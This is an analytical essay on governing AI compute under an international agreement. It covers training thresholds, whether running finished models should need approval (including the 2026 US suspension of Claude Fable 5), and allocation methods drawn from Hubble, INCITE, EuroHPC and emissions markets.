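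Some treaty drafts depend less on tests than others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban the development of systems above an agreed level of compute. The treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would require rigorous oversight above its threshold, and audits of the models. The second approach makes better use of a compute threshold, which everyone agrees is crude, provided that the auditors are competent and can stop a run before it finishes.

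Reviewers could also ask the developer for a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Belfield wants national regulators to demand. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that international approval of a safety case might be the ideal basis for permission, but they used compute thresholds because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough. A persuasive safety case could get a dangerous run approved, particularly if the developer knew much more about the model than the reviewers did.

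Purpose is the easiest of the four criteria to misrepresent. Reviewers would still find it hard to do without, because they have to decide whether to grant an exception before there is a finished model to test.

### Are the limits too low?

Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers who cross either threshold take on extra duties but may still train the model. People who discussed the draft online warned that governments were unlikely to take seriously a ban on training runs too small to count as frontier development under these laws.

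Another reader objected to the limit of 16 unmonitored chips. The largest training runs in late 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. Repeating one on 16 H100s would take roughly 2,000 years. The reader suggested allowing 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years to produce a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

MIRI agrees that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets its limits well below them because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. AI companies use scaling laws to predict how much better a larger model will predict text, but nobody can reliably translate that improvement into the ability to build a weapon or automate AI research. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay fixed. Negotiators therefore cannot calculate a safe maximum, and MIRI compares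 them to a driver in fog who should brake because there is a cliff ahead at an unknown distance.

It also argues that the distance may be short. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same compute at the time MIRI was writing.

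The argument for caution is strong if a single mistake could be fatal, but it does not determine a specific limit. It would support 10²³ FLOP about as well as 10²⁴. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement, and it is willing to change the figure. One commenter thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. No inspectorate could enforce a limit that low, so a treaty based on compute depends on the commenter being wrong.

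The largest training runs of 2025 used 500 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling allows. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and suspects that this is too low. If that rate continued, a run at the ceiling could match the largest 2025 runs in just under six years. The ceiling could probably be somewhat higher for a short pause. But Scher and colleagues are preparing for a halt of perhaps decades, and over that time even slow algorithmic progress despite the ban on research would matter.

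The limit for approval seems easier to relax. Scher and colleagues write that models trained at around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and they want to watch this range partly to learn whether algorithms are improving despite the ban. The technical body could learn much of this if developers of smaller runs declared their code and inspectors visited a random sample. At the price MIRI gives for a run at the maximum, the hospital's training would cost about $50,000. Sending an American and a Chinese inspector to Nairobi to approve it might well cost a good part of that.

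## Would running a finished model need approval too?

The hospital's finished lung model would fit on a single H100, so the hospital could keep a copy in its basement, where outsiders would struggle to interfere with it. But most organisations depend on a much larger model that somebody else owns, running in somebody else's data centre, often abroad. A Kenyan software company might use one to translate patients' notes for fifty clinics. If an approving body ordered the operator to switch the model off, all fifty clinics would lose the translation service, even if Kenya had no vote in the decision.

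Reviewers who stop a finished model from running take away something that people may already rely on at work, whereas refusing a training run delays a model that nobody uses yet.

### What the treaty drafts leave running

Current rules mostly do not cover inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and finds that none of them imposes any obligation on inference.

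Scher and colleagues also focus on training. Under their agreement, companies could keep running existing services, such as today's versions of ChatGPT, and inspectors would mainly check that the chips were not training anything new. They consider this much easier than checking that an existing model is not doing something dangerous.

Training a model needs far more communication between chips than running a finished one. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of updates at 16-bit precision is about 140 gigabytes, while a 500-word answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger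 training run. Cloud companies may not need new equipment to tell the difference between training and inference. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think these companies could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, and measure the compute used, without seeing a customer's code or data.

The approving body would still have a lot of indirect control over inference. If inspectors could not establish what a data centre's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, which would also stop any harmless services running on them. Scher and colleagues would also allow mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable such chips remotely. The similar article published by If Anyone Builds It requires owners to switch the chips off but does not mention disabling them remotely.

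The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving room for replacements and modest growth in approved uses. A company wouldn't need permission to offer an old model to a million new customers, but it might be unable to buy the chips to serve them. Scher and colleagues mention barring countries outside the agreement from online services as a possible further restriction, which could cut off their access to models altogether.

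Scher and colleagues admit that their approach only works while the available models are safe to run. If using a model could cause a catastrophe or automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures. As of August 2025, they thought that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is now well over a year old, and companies have since released much stronger models.

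### Requests, customers, models and operators

To control inference, an approving body could approve each request, each customer, each model, or each operator (the company that runs the model for others).

A rough estimate is enough to rule out human review of single requests. OpenAI reported earlier this year that its programming interfaces, through which other companies' software uses its models, process more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 330 tokens, so

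15,000,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 45 million people

would have to be reading at any moment to keep up. If they read only one request in a thousand, the office would still need about 190,000 employees working 40 hours a week. This covers one company and leaves out ChatGPT itself. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company now has 1.2 billion weekly users.

Cryptography does not solve this either. An operator can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which the proof took 803 seconds for one inference by Llama-13B, a fairly small model. The proof also would not show whether the answer was harmful.

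Software can screen requests quickly enough, and many AI companies already use it to look for people trying to make biological weapons. An approving body could test this software and require operators to use it. But the body would then be approving the operator's safeguards, and would never see most of the requests.

Reviewing customers is more realistic, though there are many of them. OpenAI (2025) said that 4 million developers had built products with its models, and businessnovinite.bg's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години* reported that OpenAI's models reach more than two million companies. Cloud companies can check a customer who wants thousands of chips for a three-month training run. Ansari points out that the same checks are harder for inference customers, because they send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by other software. The Kenyan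 company might pass every check without knowing much about the people who use its translation service.

| Unit of approval | Roughly how many | What reviewers could judge | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Probably billions a day | Whether this particular use is harmful | Almost everything, unless software does the work |
| Customer | Millions of companies and developers | Who is asking, and for what stated purpose | Customers who lie or resell their access |
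| Model | 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 | What the model can do in tests | Abilities that appear later, with new tools or longer reasoning |
| Operator | Nine very large cloud companies named by Heim and colleagues, and many smaller ones | Safeguards, records and security | Harmful uses that pass the safeguards |

An international office with a few hundred staff could handle only the last two. It would probably test each powerful model once and let approved operators run it, provided they screened requests and kept records. Cloud companies could enforce the office's decisions. Heim and colleagues suggest these companies could refuse to run an unlicensed model or serve an unlicensed developer.

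This would work best with operators who want to comply. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules. If the United States or China were the operator, the approving body would have to rely on inspectors in the building and on the other government being suspicious enough to watch closely.

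### When running a model helps to build one

Approval by model and operator also depends on reviewers being able to distinguish running a model (inference) from training one. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because producing the attempts that the developer scores is inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training when developers spread this kind of training over many sites. Around 80 per cent of the compute would then look like ordinary use of a model.

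An honest developer would declare all of it as training, but a dishonest one could produce the attempts in one data centre, call this a customer service, and adjust the parameters in another. If the whole run took 4 × 10²² FLOP, the adjustments would take only 8 × 10²¹, which is below the threshold for approval. Slow connections would be less of an obstacle than usual, because reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges of parameters between machines.

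Research is even harder to recognise. An engineer might ask a model to find a more efficient training algorithm, write the code and analyse the results. An inspector who measured electricity and network traffic could hardly tell this work from a company fixing its payroll software. A person or a screening program would have to look at the requests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that broad oversight of compute is more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the regulator has to learn what people are using the compute for.

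### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government intervened against Fable 5, a model already in public use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released it on 9 June. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with added safeguards that block or redirect sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model without US permission. The company switched both models off for everyone the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive based on national security powers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department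 had sent it.

The government therefore caused the suspension, but it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance. It presumably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, and the order even covered its own foreign employees. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed nationality checks. An approving body that restricted a class of customers could easily end up banning the whole model without intending to.

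The government issued the order because of a suspected jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. A government partner, identified as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), had reported it. The government believed that the method gave Fable abilities close to those of Mythos, which experts considered unusually good at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing the problem down and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

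The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. That testing did not protect the model for even a week, so a company that passed an approving body's tests might still be unable to promise customers reliable service.

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reported that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) noted that neither side explained what had changed technically. Other developers therefore could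 not learn from the decision how to avoid a similar suspension.

Existing Fable sessions abruptly ended in errors and requests from other companies' software failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in both Britain and the United States and had raised the issue of technological sovereignty. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover.

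The government handled OpenAI's next model differently, asking the company to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Approving each customer was practical here because the list was short and nobody else had the model yet.

These cases involve one government and companies on its own territory. An international council that decided by consensus would probably be slower to suspend a model. It might also be slower to restore it, because a single member could keep the model switched off if lifting the suspension also needed consensus.

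### Should inference be left alone?

Privacy is a strong reason not to require approval for running a finished model. A review of a training run mostly concerns the developer, but monitoring individual requests can expose what users ask about their health, work or politics. Even a company's own safeguards can raise privacy problems. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and a hospital might be unable to accept that condition for its patients' records.

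Strict review could also drive users towards models they can download and run on their own chips, where nobody would screen their requests. Some critics of the Fable suspension complained that it gave Chinese developers of such models time to catch up.

But unlimited inference could undermine the limits on training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might match those above it if it used enough compute while running. Ansari suggests that an ability that normally requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model made many attempts at each problem. A developer could then stay within the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues and make up the difference with inference that needs no approval.

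At present, many techniques for getting more out of a model with extra inference compute stop helping after a while, and a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more. But researchers may find better techniques, and the agreement's list of approved training methods would not cover those that leave the parameters unchanged, such as new ways of prompting. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to watch for such discoveries. If one made an old model dangerous, the body could lower the limits on future training, but this would not affect copies already running.

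It seems reasonable to exempt small models and older ones that people have used widely without serious harm. The case for review is much stronger for the most capable new models, because their developers and testers may discover a dangerous ability only after release. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. A body with this power would still have to consider how a suspension would affect the fifty Kenyan clinics, which could cope far more easily if they had another approved model ready.

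## How do shared observatories, supercomputers and public AI programmes choose their users?

An approving body with too few chips would have to turn away some workloads that it considered safe. Scientists have faced this problem for decades, because the best telescopes and supercomputers attract far more applicants than they can serve. The institutions that run them usually ask independent experts to rank the applications, then allocate time from the top of the list, rather than auctioning it or reserving it for past users.

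### A year's selection for the Hubble telescope

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore chooses the Hubble Space Telescope's observations, normally once a year. It allocates time in orbits of the Earth, each lasting about an hour and a half. Astronomers submitted 884 proposals by the deadline of 16 April 2026 (Hamanowicz 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). The 780 main observing proposals requested 20,487 orbits, about 7.5 times the number available. STScI automatically rejected two more proposals that arrived late.

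Reviewers had until 8 May to report conflicts of interest and until 29 May to grade their assigned proposals independently. The proposals with the lowest grades then usually drop out. Neill Reid, STScI's associate director for science, said in *HST TAC* (Reid, 2020) that panels did not discuss the bottom 40 per cent unless somebody asked to revive a proposal.

Most of the others go to one of eight panels, each covering a field such as exoplanets or galaxies. According to STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*, reviewers give equally weighted grades for how far a project would advance its own specialty, how much it would matter to other astronomers, and whether it is feasible and needs Hubble. The institute's instrument scientists settle technical questions. Each panel ranks its proposals and recommends them from the top until its orbits run out. A separate committee, made up mainly of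 the panel heads, considers the largest projects. STScI's director then makes the final allocation.

In 2025 the director accepted 151 of 800 proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope (STScI, *HST Cycle 33*, 2025). Competition is stiffer for the newer James Webb Space Telescope, where 225 of 2,568 proposals succeeded in the latest round (STScI, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026).

STScI tells reviewers to accept or reject each Hubble proposal as it stands. Under this rule, the hospital team would get either all of the 27,000 chip-hours it wanted or none, rather than 9,000 and a model that misses rare diseases. The rule protects the quality of the approved projects but leaves more applicants with nothing.

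The rule for dividing orbits between panels is riskier to copy. Each panel's pool is proportional to the orbits its applicants request, so a field can enlarge its share by asking for more. Astronomers have to justify the size of their requests, which discourages them from asking for too much. But a compute pool that divided its chips between medicine and climate science this way would give more to whichever field overstated its needs more convincingly.

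### Reviewing proposals without names

When many good proposals fall near the cut-off, even a slight prejudice can decide who gets time. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in all eleven Hubble rounds he examined. The gap in any one round could have been chance, but its consistency suggested a systematic effect. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, examined 15,545 applications from sixteen rounds and found success rates of 23 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women.

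This difference does not prove that reviewers were biased because, as Johnson and Kirk acknowledge, women might have had less access to mentors and collaborators who could help them write a strong proposal. Stronger evidence came from two observers who attended the panels in 2017. They found no discernible gender bias in the grades that reviewers gave individually, but the usual gap appeared in the final results. Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* reports that almost half of the panel discussions included a focus on the people behind the proposals. Reputations probably influenced the discussions, although one year's observations are too little to be sure.

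STScI had already tried removing the lead investigator's name from the front page, replacing first names with initials and listing the team alphabetically. In 2018 it introduced dual-anonymous review, in which reviewers and applicants do not know each other's identities. It added "levelers" to the panels, who could step in if reviewers began discussing the applicants instead of the science. Panels could read about a team's expertise only after they had finished the ranking. They could then flag a team that seemed unable to do the work, but they could not recommend a replacement.

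In the first anonymous round, women succeeded with 12 of 138 proposals (8.7 per cent) and men with 28 of 351 (8.0 per cent). A year earlier, among medium and large proposals, women had succeeded with 13 per cent and men with 24 per cent. The reversal depends on a single proposal, because with one fewer success the women's rate would also have been 8.0 per cent. Reid warned against drawing broad conclusions.

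Results over a longer period are encouraging but less dramatic. Men's success rates at Hubble were again higher than women's in the next three rounds, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a paper about proposals for the European X-ray telescope XMM-Newton. The paper found that XMM-Newton, which did not use anonymous review, had gender outcomes comparable to Hubble's after the change, and concluded that there was no strong case for introducing anonymous review there. Reid put Hubble's average gap at five percentage points before the change and one point over the first three anonymous rounds. Johnson and Kirk also found a smaller gap, but they counted the earlier, partial changes as part of the reform, so their result does not isolate the effect of hiding names completely.

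Newcomers gained much more. In 2017, people who had never led a Hubble project led 21 of the 340 accepted proposals (6 per cent). They led 51 of 182 (28 per cent) in 2019 and 55 of 168 (33 per cent) in 2020, and their share was still 30 per cent in 2025. There was no control group, and other changes may have attracted more newcomers, but the increase is large and has lasted. By June 2020 the panels had not flagged any highly ranked team as unfit to carry out its project.

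An approving body could use anonymous review to allocate chips but probably not to grant permission. Reviewers who judge whether a biology model is dangerous need to know whether a hospital or a newly registered company will hold it. The body's security staff could check the applicant first and then send an anonymised application to the allocation panel. This would help small and unknown applicants most. The panel could still easily guess who wanted to train one of the world's largest models, and a project based on Kenyan patients' scans would also be hard to disguise.

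### American and European supercomputers

The US Department of Energy runs a comparable competition for supercomputer time through INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). INCITE distributes up to 60 per cent of the time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. For 2026, its committee received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours (a node is one of the many servers that make up a supercomputer), according to INCITE (2026). The department chose 75 projects, according to the Oak Ridge computing centre (OLCF, 2026).

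More than half of the applicants succeeded, a far better rate than at Hubble. Even so, applicants for INCITE's 2020 awards requested more than three times the computing time available, according to Berkeley Lab.

Anyone in the world, including companies, can apply to INCITE. It opened its call for 2027 on 8 April 2026, closed it on 15 June and expected to announce the winners in November. International panels judge the research, while the computing centres judge whether the team can use the machine effectively. A committee of the programme's manager and senior staff from the centres then selects the winners, mainly by potential impact.

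Before applying, teams can ask for some of the computing time that centre directors allocate at their discretion, and use it to adapt their software and collect measurements for the application. This helps newcomers, who would otherwise have to prove that they could use a machine they had never tried. Winners sign a user agreement and report on their progress during the year. For awards longer than a year, reviewers check annually whether the team has met its milestones.

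INCITE also sets aside 10 per cent of its time for people who received their doctorate within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews, but the managers consider the good ones separately. INCITE made 14 such awards for 2026. A reserve like this guarantees newcomers some time, whereas anonymous review only removes one of their disadvantages.

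Our hospital in Nairobi could apply to INCITE, but its project is too small. Awards normally range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. The hospital's 27,000 chip-hours would be about a twentieth of the smallest normal award, even if each node contained only one chip, so INCITE would probably suggest a smaller programme.

In Europe, the EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). The EU's share of a machine's time is proportional to its financial contribution (EuroHPC JU, 2021). The EU contributed €53.6 million, or 35 per cent, of the €153.1 million budget for mid-range machines and upgrades (Axner, 2026). The same share of the Czech supercomputer Karolina is reserved for EuroHPC's calls, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* (2025). The EU's share rises to 50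 per cent on some of the largest machines.

A financial contribution therefore secures time for a group of users, but does not guarantee it to any one of them. Within the EU's share, independent experts evaluate most applications. EuroHPC's governing board sets the access rights and may grant a small percentage of the time without a call for applications. This arrangement is a good compromise for a compute pool, because states probably would not pay if an expert panel could give all the time to other countries. A state that could not contribute would need another way to get access to the chips.

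Access is free, but applicants generally have to be based in the EU or in a country associated with its research or digital programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The hospital would not qualify unless Kenya was associated with one of those programmes. Under a call by EuroHPC JU (2024), users must submit a final report within three months of finishing.

By January 2026 EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. The average award, about 62,000 node-hours, is much smaller than a normal INCITE award, although nodes differ between machines. Cordova Morey puts the wait for a decision at four months for regular projects and six for the largest. The largest projects had application deadlines on 27 April and 19 October 2026, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*. A team that missed the April deadline and applied in October would get an answer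 in about April 2027.

### Public programmes for AI

AI can change a lot in a year, so EuroHPC has created faster routes for AI projects. Its AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical support, mainly to help European companies and researchers build AI models. There are 19 in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU. Up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's overall share of computing time can go to industrial AI projects, and smaller companies pay nothing (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

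Applicants choose an access route mainly by who they are and how much compute they need. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three routes for industry, and Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, gives their limits. Researchers use a separate route, which is also open to public bodies and to companies in EU-funded research, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*.

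| Route | Intended users | Amount | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Smaller companies, start-ups and beginners | A small trial lasting one to three months | First come, first served, after basic checks |
| Fast Lane | Smaller companies and start-ups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours in three months | Applicants must show what they need |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over up to a year | The AI Factories' Industrial Innovation Group decides |
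| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and some companies | A fixed amount | Expert review, taking about a month |

Playground applicants get an answer within two working days because staff check only their eligibility and the technical details, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories*. Staff do not compare the merits of beginners' projects. This works as long as each project is small and there is enough capacity for most of them. If demand grew, the first to apply would get the time, and they would probably include large companies with staff who watch for new calls, unless the rules excluded them.

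The same lung project at a European hospital would be small enough for the Fast Lane, but the hospital, as a public research institution, would normally have to use the science route and wait about a month. If its researchers founded a start-up, they could try the Fast Lane. An approving body with separate routes should expect applicants to reorganise to qualify for the easiest one.

In July, EuroHPC launched a call for AI gigafactories, a larger kind of facility (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). The United States has a public AI compute programme called the National AI Research Resource, Britain has the AI Research Resource, and India has the IndiaAI Mission. Because these programmes are national, their governments do not have to negotiate every rule with other countries. EuroHPC is therefore probably the closest existing model for an international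 pool, although its members already share many laws and institutions.

### Merit is not the same as safety

These programmes mostly assume that their applicants are harmless. INCITE's published selection criteria cover the research, the team and its use of the machine, but not the risk of misuse. Applicants must declare export-controlled data and software, mainly so that the computing centre can protect that material. For 2026, INCITE awarded a University of Chicago team 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to design working proteins from written instructions. The project could be very useful for medicine and nothing suggests that it is dangerous, but a reviewer on an approving body would also ask whether the resulting model could help somebody design a toxin.

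INCITE can also award a lot of compute. It gave a University of Michigan team a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for materials science. Suppose that each node did only as much work as one H100 at half its rated speed. The award would then allow

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 495 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is almost twice the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run. The team may well spread the time over many smaller runs, and a materials model is unlikely to be among the most dangerous. Still, if a pool adopted INCITE's procedure unchanged, scientists could approve a prohibited run on scientific merit alone.

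Hubble's panels accept proposals until the orbits run out, so a project just below the line would get in if the telescope had twice as much time. That is sensible for astronomy, but a dangerous workload does not become safer when the pool buys more chips. Reviewers should therefore decide which workloads to permit by a fixed standard, even if that means approving everything one year and nothing the next, and rank only those that pass. Adding a question about danger to the grading sheet would not be enough, because the score needed for approval would still depend on supply.

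An international body would also need stricter rules on conflicts of interest than Hubble's. Hubble's reviewers must step aside if they or a close collaborator are involved in a proposal, or if they have a competing one, but not merely because they work at the same university as an applicant. A Chinese reviewer might have no personal connection to a Chinese company and still be under pressure from Beijing, and an American reviewer could face similar pressure from Washington. A large panel could exclude reviewers from the applicant's country, but the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could not, because it requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve every run.

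An approving body would struggle to find neutral experts to review commercial AI workloads. Johnson and Kirk describe Hubble's reviewers as volunteers from the astronomical community, and many of them apply for time themselves in other years. AI developers would be much less willing to show their training methods to competitors' staff. INCITE partly avoids this problem by barring proprietary information from proposals, but an approving body could hardly judge a training run without seeing how it worked. It would probably need permanent staff who had signed confidentiality agreements and could not soon return to a competitor.

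A reserved share for newcomers would be easier to adopt, and a global pool might need one for countries as well as for young researchers. Hubble accepts proposals worldwide, but in 2026 researchers in the United States led 618 of the 884 proposals, while researchers in Africa led one, from Algeria. No investigators from Kenya took part. Fair reviewers cannot correct this, because they can only choose among the proposals they receive. A compute pool for poorer countries would have to help people prepare applications, perhaps by offering trial time as the American centres do. Otherwise, much of the reserved time might go unused.

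The biggest difference between these institutions and a body that approves work on pooled AI compute would be the consequences of a refusal. An astronomer whom Hubble rejects can revise the proposal and apply again, or try another telescope. Rejected INCITE applicants may be able to use a smaller supercomputer or pay a cloud company. These alternatives are sometimes poor. INCITE says that the projects it chooses typically cannot be done anywhere else, and Hubble's reviewers ask whether astronomers have already done all they can with other instruments. But neither institution tries to stop rejected applicants from working elsewhere. If an approving body controlled nearly all advanced chips, its refusal could end a project, so a success rate as low as Hubble's would be much harder to defend.

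Successful applicants would also need to know what happens when their allocation expires. The largest AI Factories awards last at most a year, which is reasonable for a training run. But if a hospital had to compete every year for the chips to run its finished model, patients could lose a service they relied on because a panel found other proposals more original.

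## Should limited compute be auctioned, given to past users or assigned by officials?

Merit review suits scientists who ask for free machine time, but a pool of AI chips would also attract companies that can pay. The approving body could auction the time. It could also give each applicant a share in proportion to past use, known as grandfathering, and perhaps let recipients trade their shares. Or officials could assign the time themselves, for example by reserving some for purposes they consider important.

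### One hundred units and three applicants

Suppose a pool has 100 units of compute for next year, and reviewers have already permitted all the workloads the applicants want to run. Laboratory A wants 70 units and bids $3 per unit. Laboratory B wants 50 and bids $2 per unit. A public-health group, C, wants 20 and bids $1 per unit. Last year A used 80 units, B used 20 and C used none.

In a uniform-price auction, the highest bids win and every winner pays the same price per unit, which in this version is the highest bid that fails. A gets its 70 units, B gets the remaining 30 and C gets nothing. B's bid for another 20 units is the highest that fails, so the price is $2 a unit and the body collects $200.

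With tradable grandfathered rights, A starts with 80 units and B with 20. A needs only 70, so it sells 10 to B, probably for close to $2 each because B wants more than A can spare. Both laboratories use the same amount of compute as under the auction, but A saves the $140 it would have paid and earns $20 from B. B spends $20 instead of $60, and the body earns nothing.

Officials could also reserve 20 free units for C and auction the other 80. A would again get 70, and B would get the remaining 10.

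| Method | A uses | B uses | C uses | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of all 100 units | 70 | 30 | 0 | The body, $200 |
| Tradable rights based on past use | 70 | 30 | 0 | A, about $20 |
| 20 units reserved, 80 auctioned | 70 | 10 | 20 | The body, $160 |

The reserve could be worthwhile even though it moves 20 units from laboratory B, which bid $2 per unit, to group C, which bid $1. C's low bid may only reflect a lack of money. If C's work also prevented illness, and this was worth $5 per unit to people outside the auction, each unit would be worth $6 if C used it and $2 if B did. The reserve would then do $80 more good than giving the 20 units to B. Officials would have to guess the $5, but they could at least use the auction price to work out what the reserve costs.

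The result also depends on honest bids. If B asked for only 30 units, the highest failing bid would be C's $1. A and B would use the same amounts as before, but the price would halve. B could do this without talking to A. Since very few companies buy compute on the largest scale, the body would probably need a minimum price.

Real workloads are also harder to divide. The hospital in Nairobi needs 64 chips for two and a half weeks, and if it won only the first week, it would pay for an unfinished model. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes combinatorial auctions, which let bidders ask for a package, such as an uninterrupted stretch of time. The hospital could then bid for the whole period and win either all of it or none.

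### Emissions permits

The European Union's Emissions Trading System is the best-known market in permits. Regulators cap total emissions, and companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit but can sell any allowances they don't need.

In the early years, power companies received most of their allowances free and made windfall profits from them. If an allowance sells for €20, a company that uses one to generate electricity gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling it. The company therefore has a reason to raise its electricity price by about that much, even though the allowance cost it nothing. Laboratory A could likewise charge its customers as if it had bought its compute at auction and keep the difference.

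*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains that governments accept this partly because they worry that companies will move to places with laxer rules. The worry is reasonable. Mondaq's *Carbon Arbitrage In AI Data Center Siting* reports that an EU allowance costs about $78 a ton and a Californian one about $29, while Texas charges nothing, and suggests that this helps explain why so many data centres go to Texas. If a compute pool charged high prices while unsupervised chips remained available elsewhere, developers would switch to those chips. That risk would be much lower for a pool that controlled nearly all advanced chips, so it could charge from the start.

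A pool may still need grandfathering to get started, because companies that have spent billions on chips will resist an agreement that makes them buy back the right to use those chips. Grandfathering would also keep existing services running. But if the body updated the shares each year, A would have a reason to run pointless jobs on its ten spare units to protect its future share. The body could prevent this by basing shares on use during a fixed past period, but that would shut out anyone who started later.

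The EU's other early mistake was to issue too many allowances, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap. The emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent since the system began in 2005, according to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026). Other climate policies and cheaper renewable energy also contributed to that fall.

Prices can also rise too fast. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market of north-eastern US states, the price of an allowance rose from about $25 in January 2026 to about $60 in early May, according to National Law Review's *State Carbon Markets*. One reason was that Virginia was about to rejoin with more emissions than allowances. Similarly, a state that brought many applicants and few chips to a compute pool would raise the price for everyone else. The carbon market keeps a reserve of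 allowances to sell when the price passes a set level, and it sold its entire 2026 reserve in the year's first auction. A compute pool could keep such a reserve only by leaving chips idle or giving them work that could wait.

### Radio licences and satellite orbits

The United States has tried several ways of allocating radio frequencies. Officials first compared rival applicants in hearings, where lawyers argued over who would serve the public best. This was slow, so in the 1980s the government began to award some licences by lottery. Lotteries are quick, but they attract people who only want to resell the licence. In the 1990s the government began holding auctions. A buyer who has paid the market price can still resell, but has much less to gain from doing so immediately.

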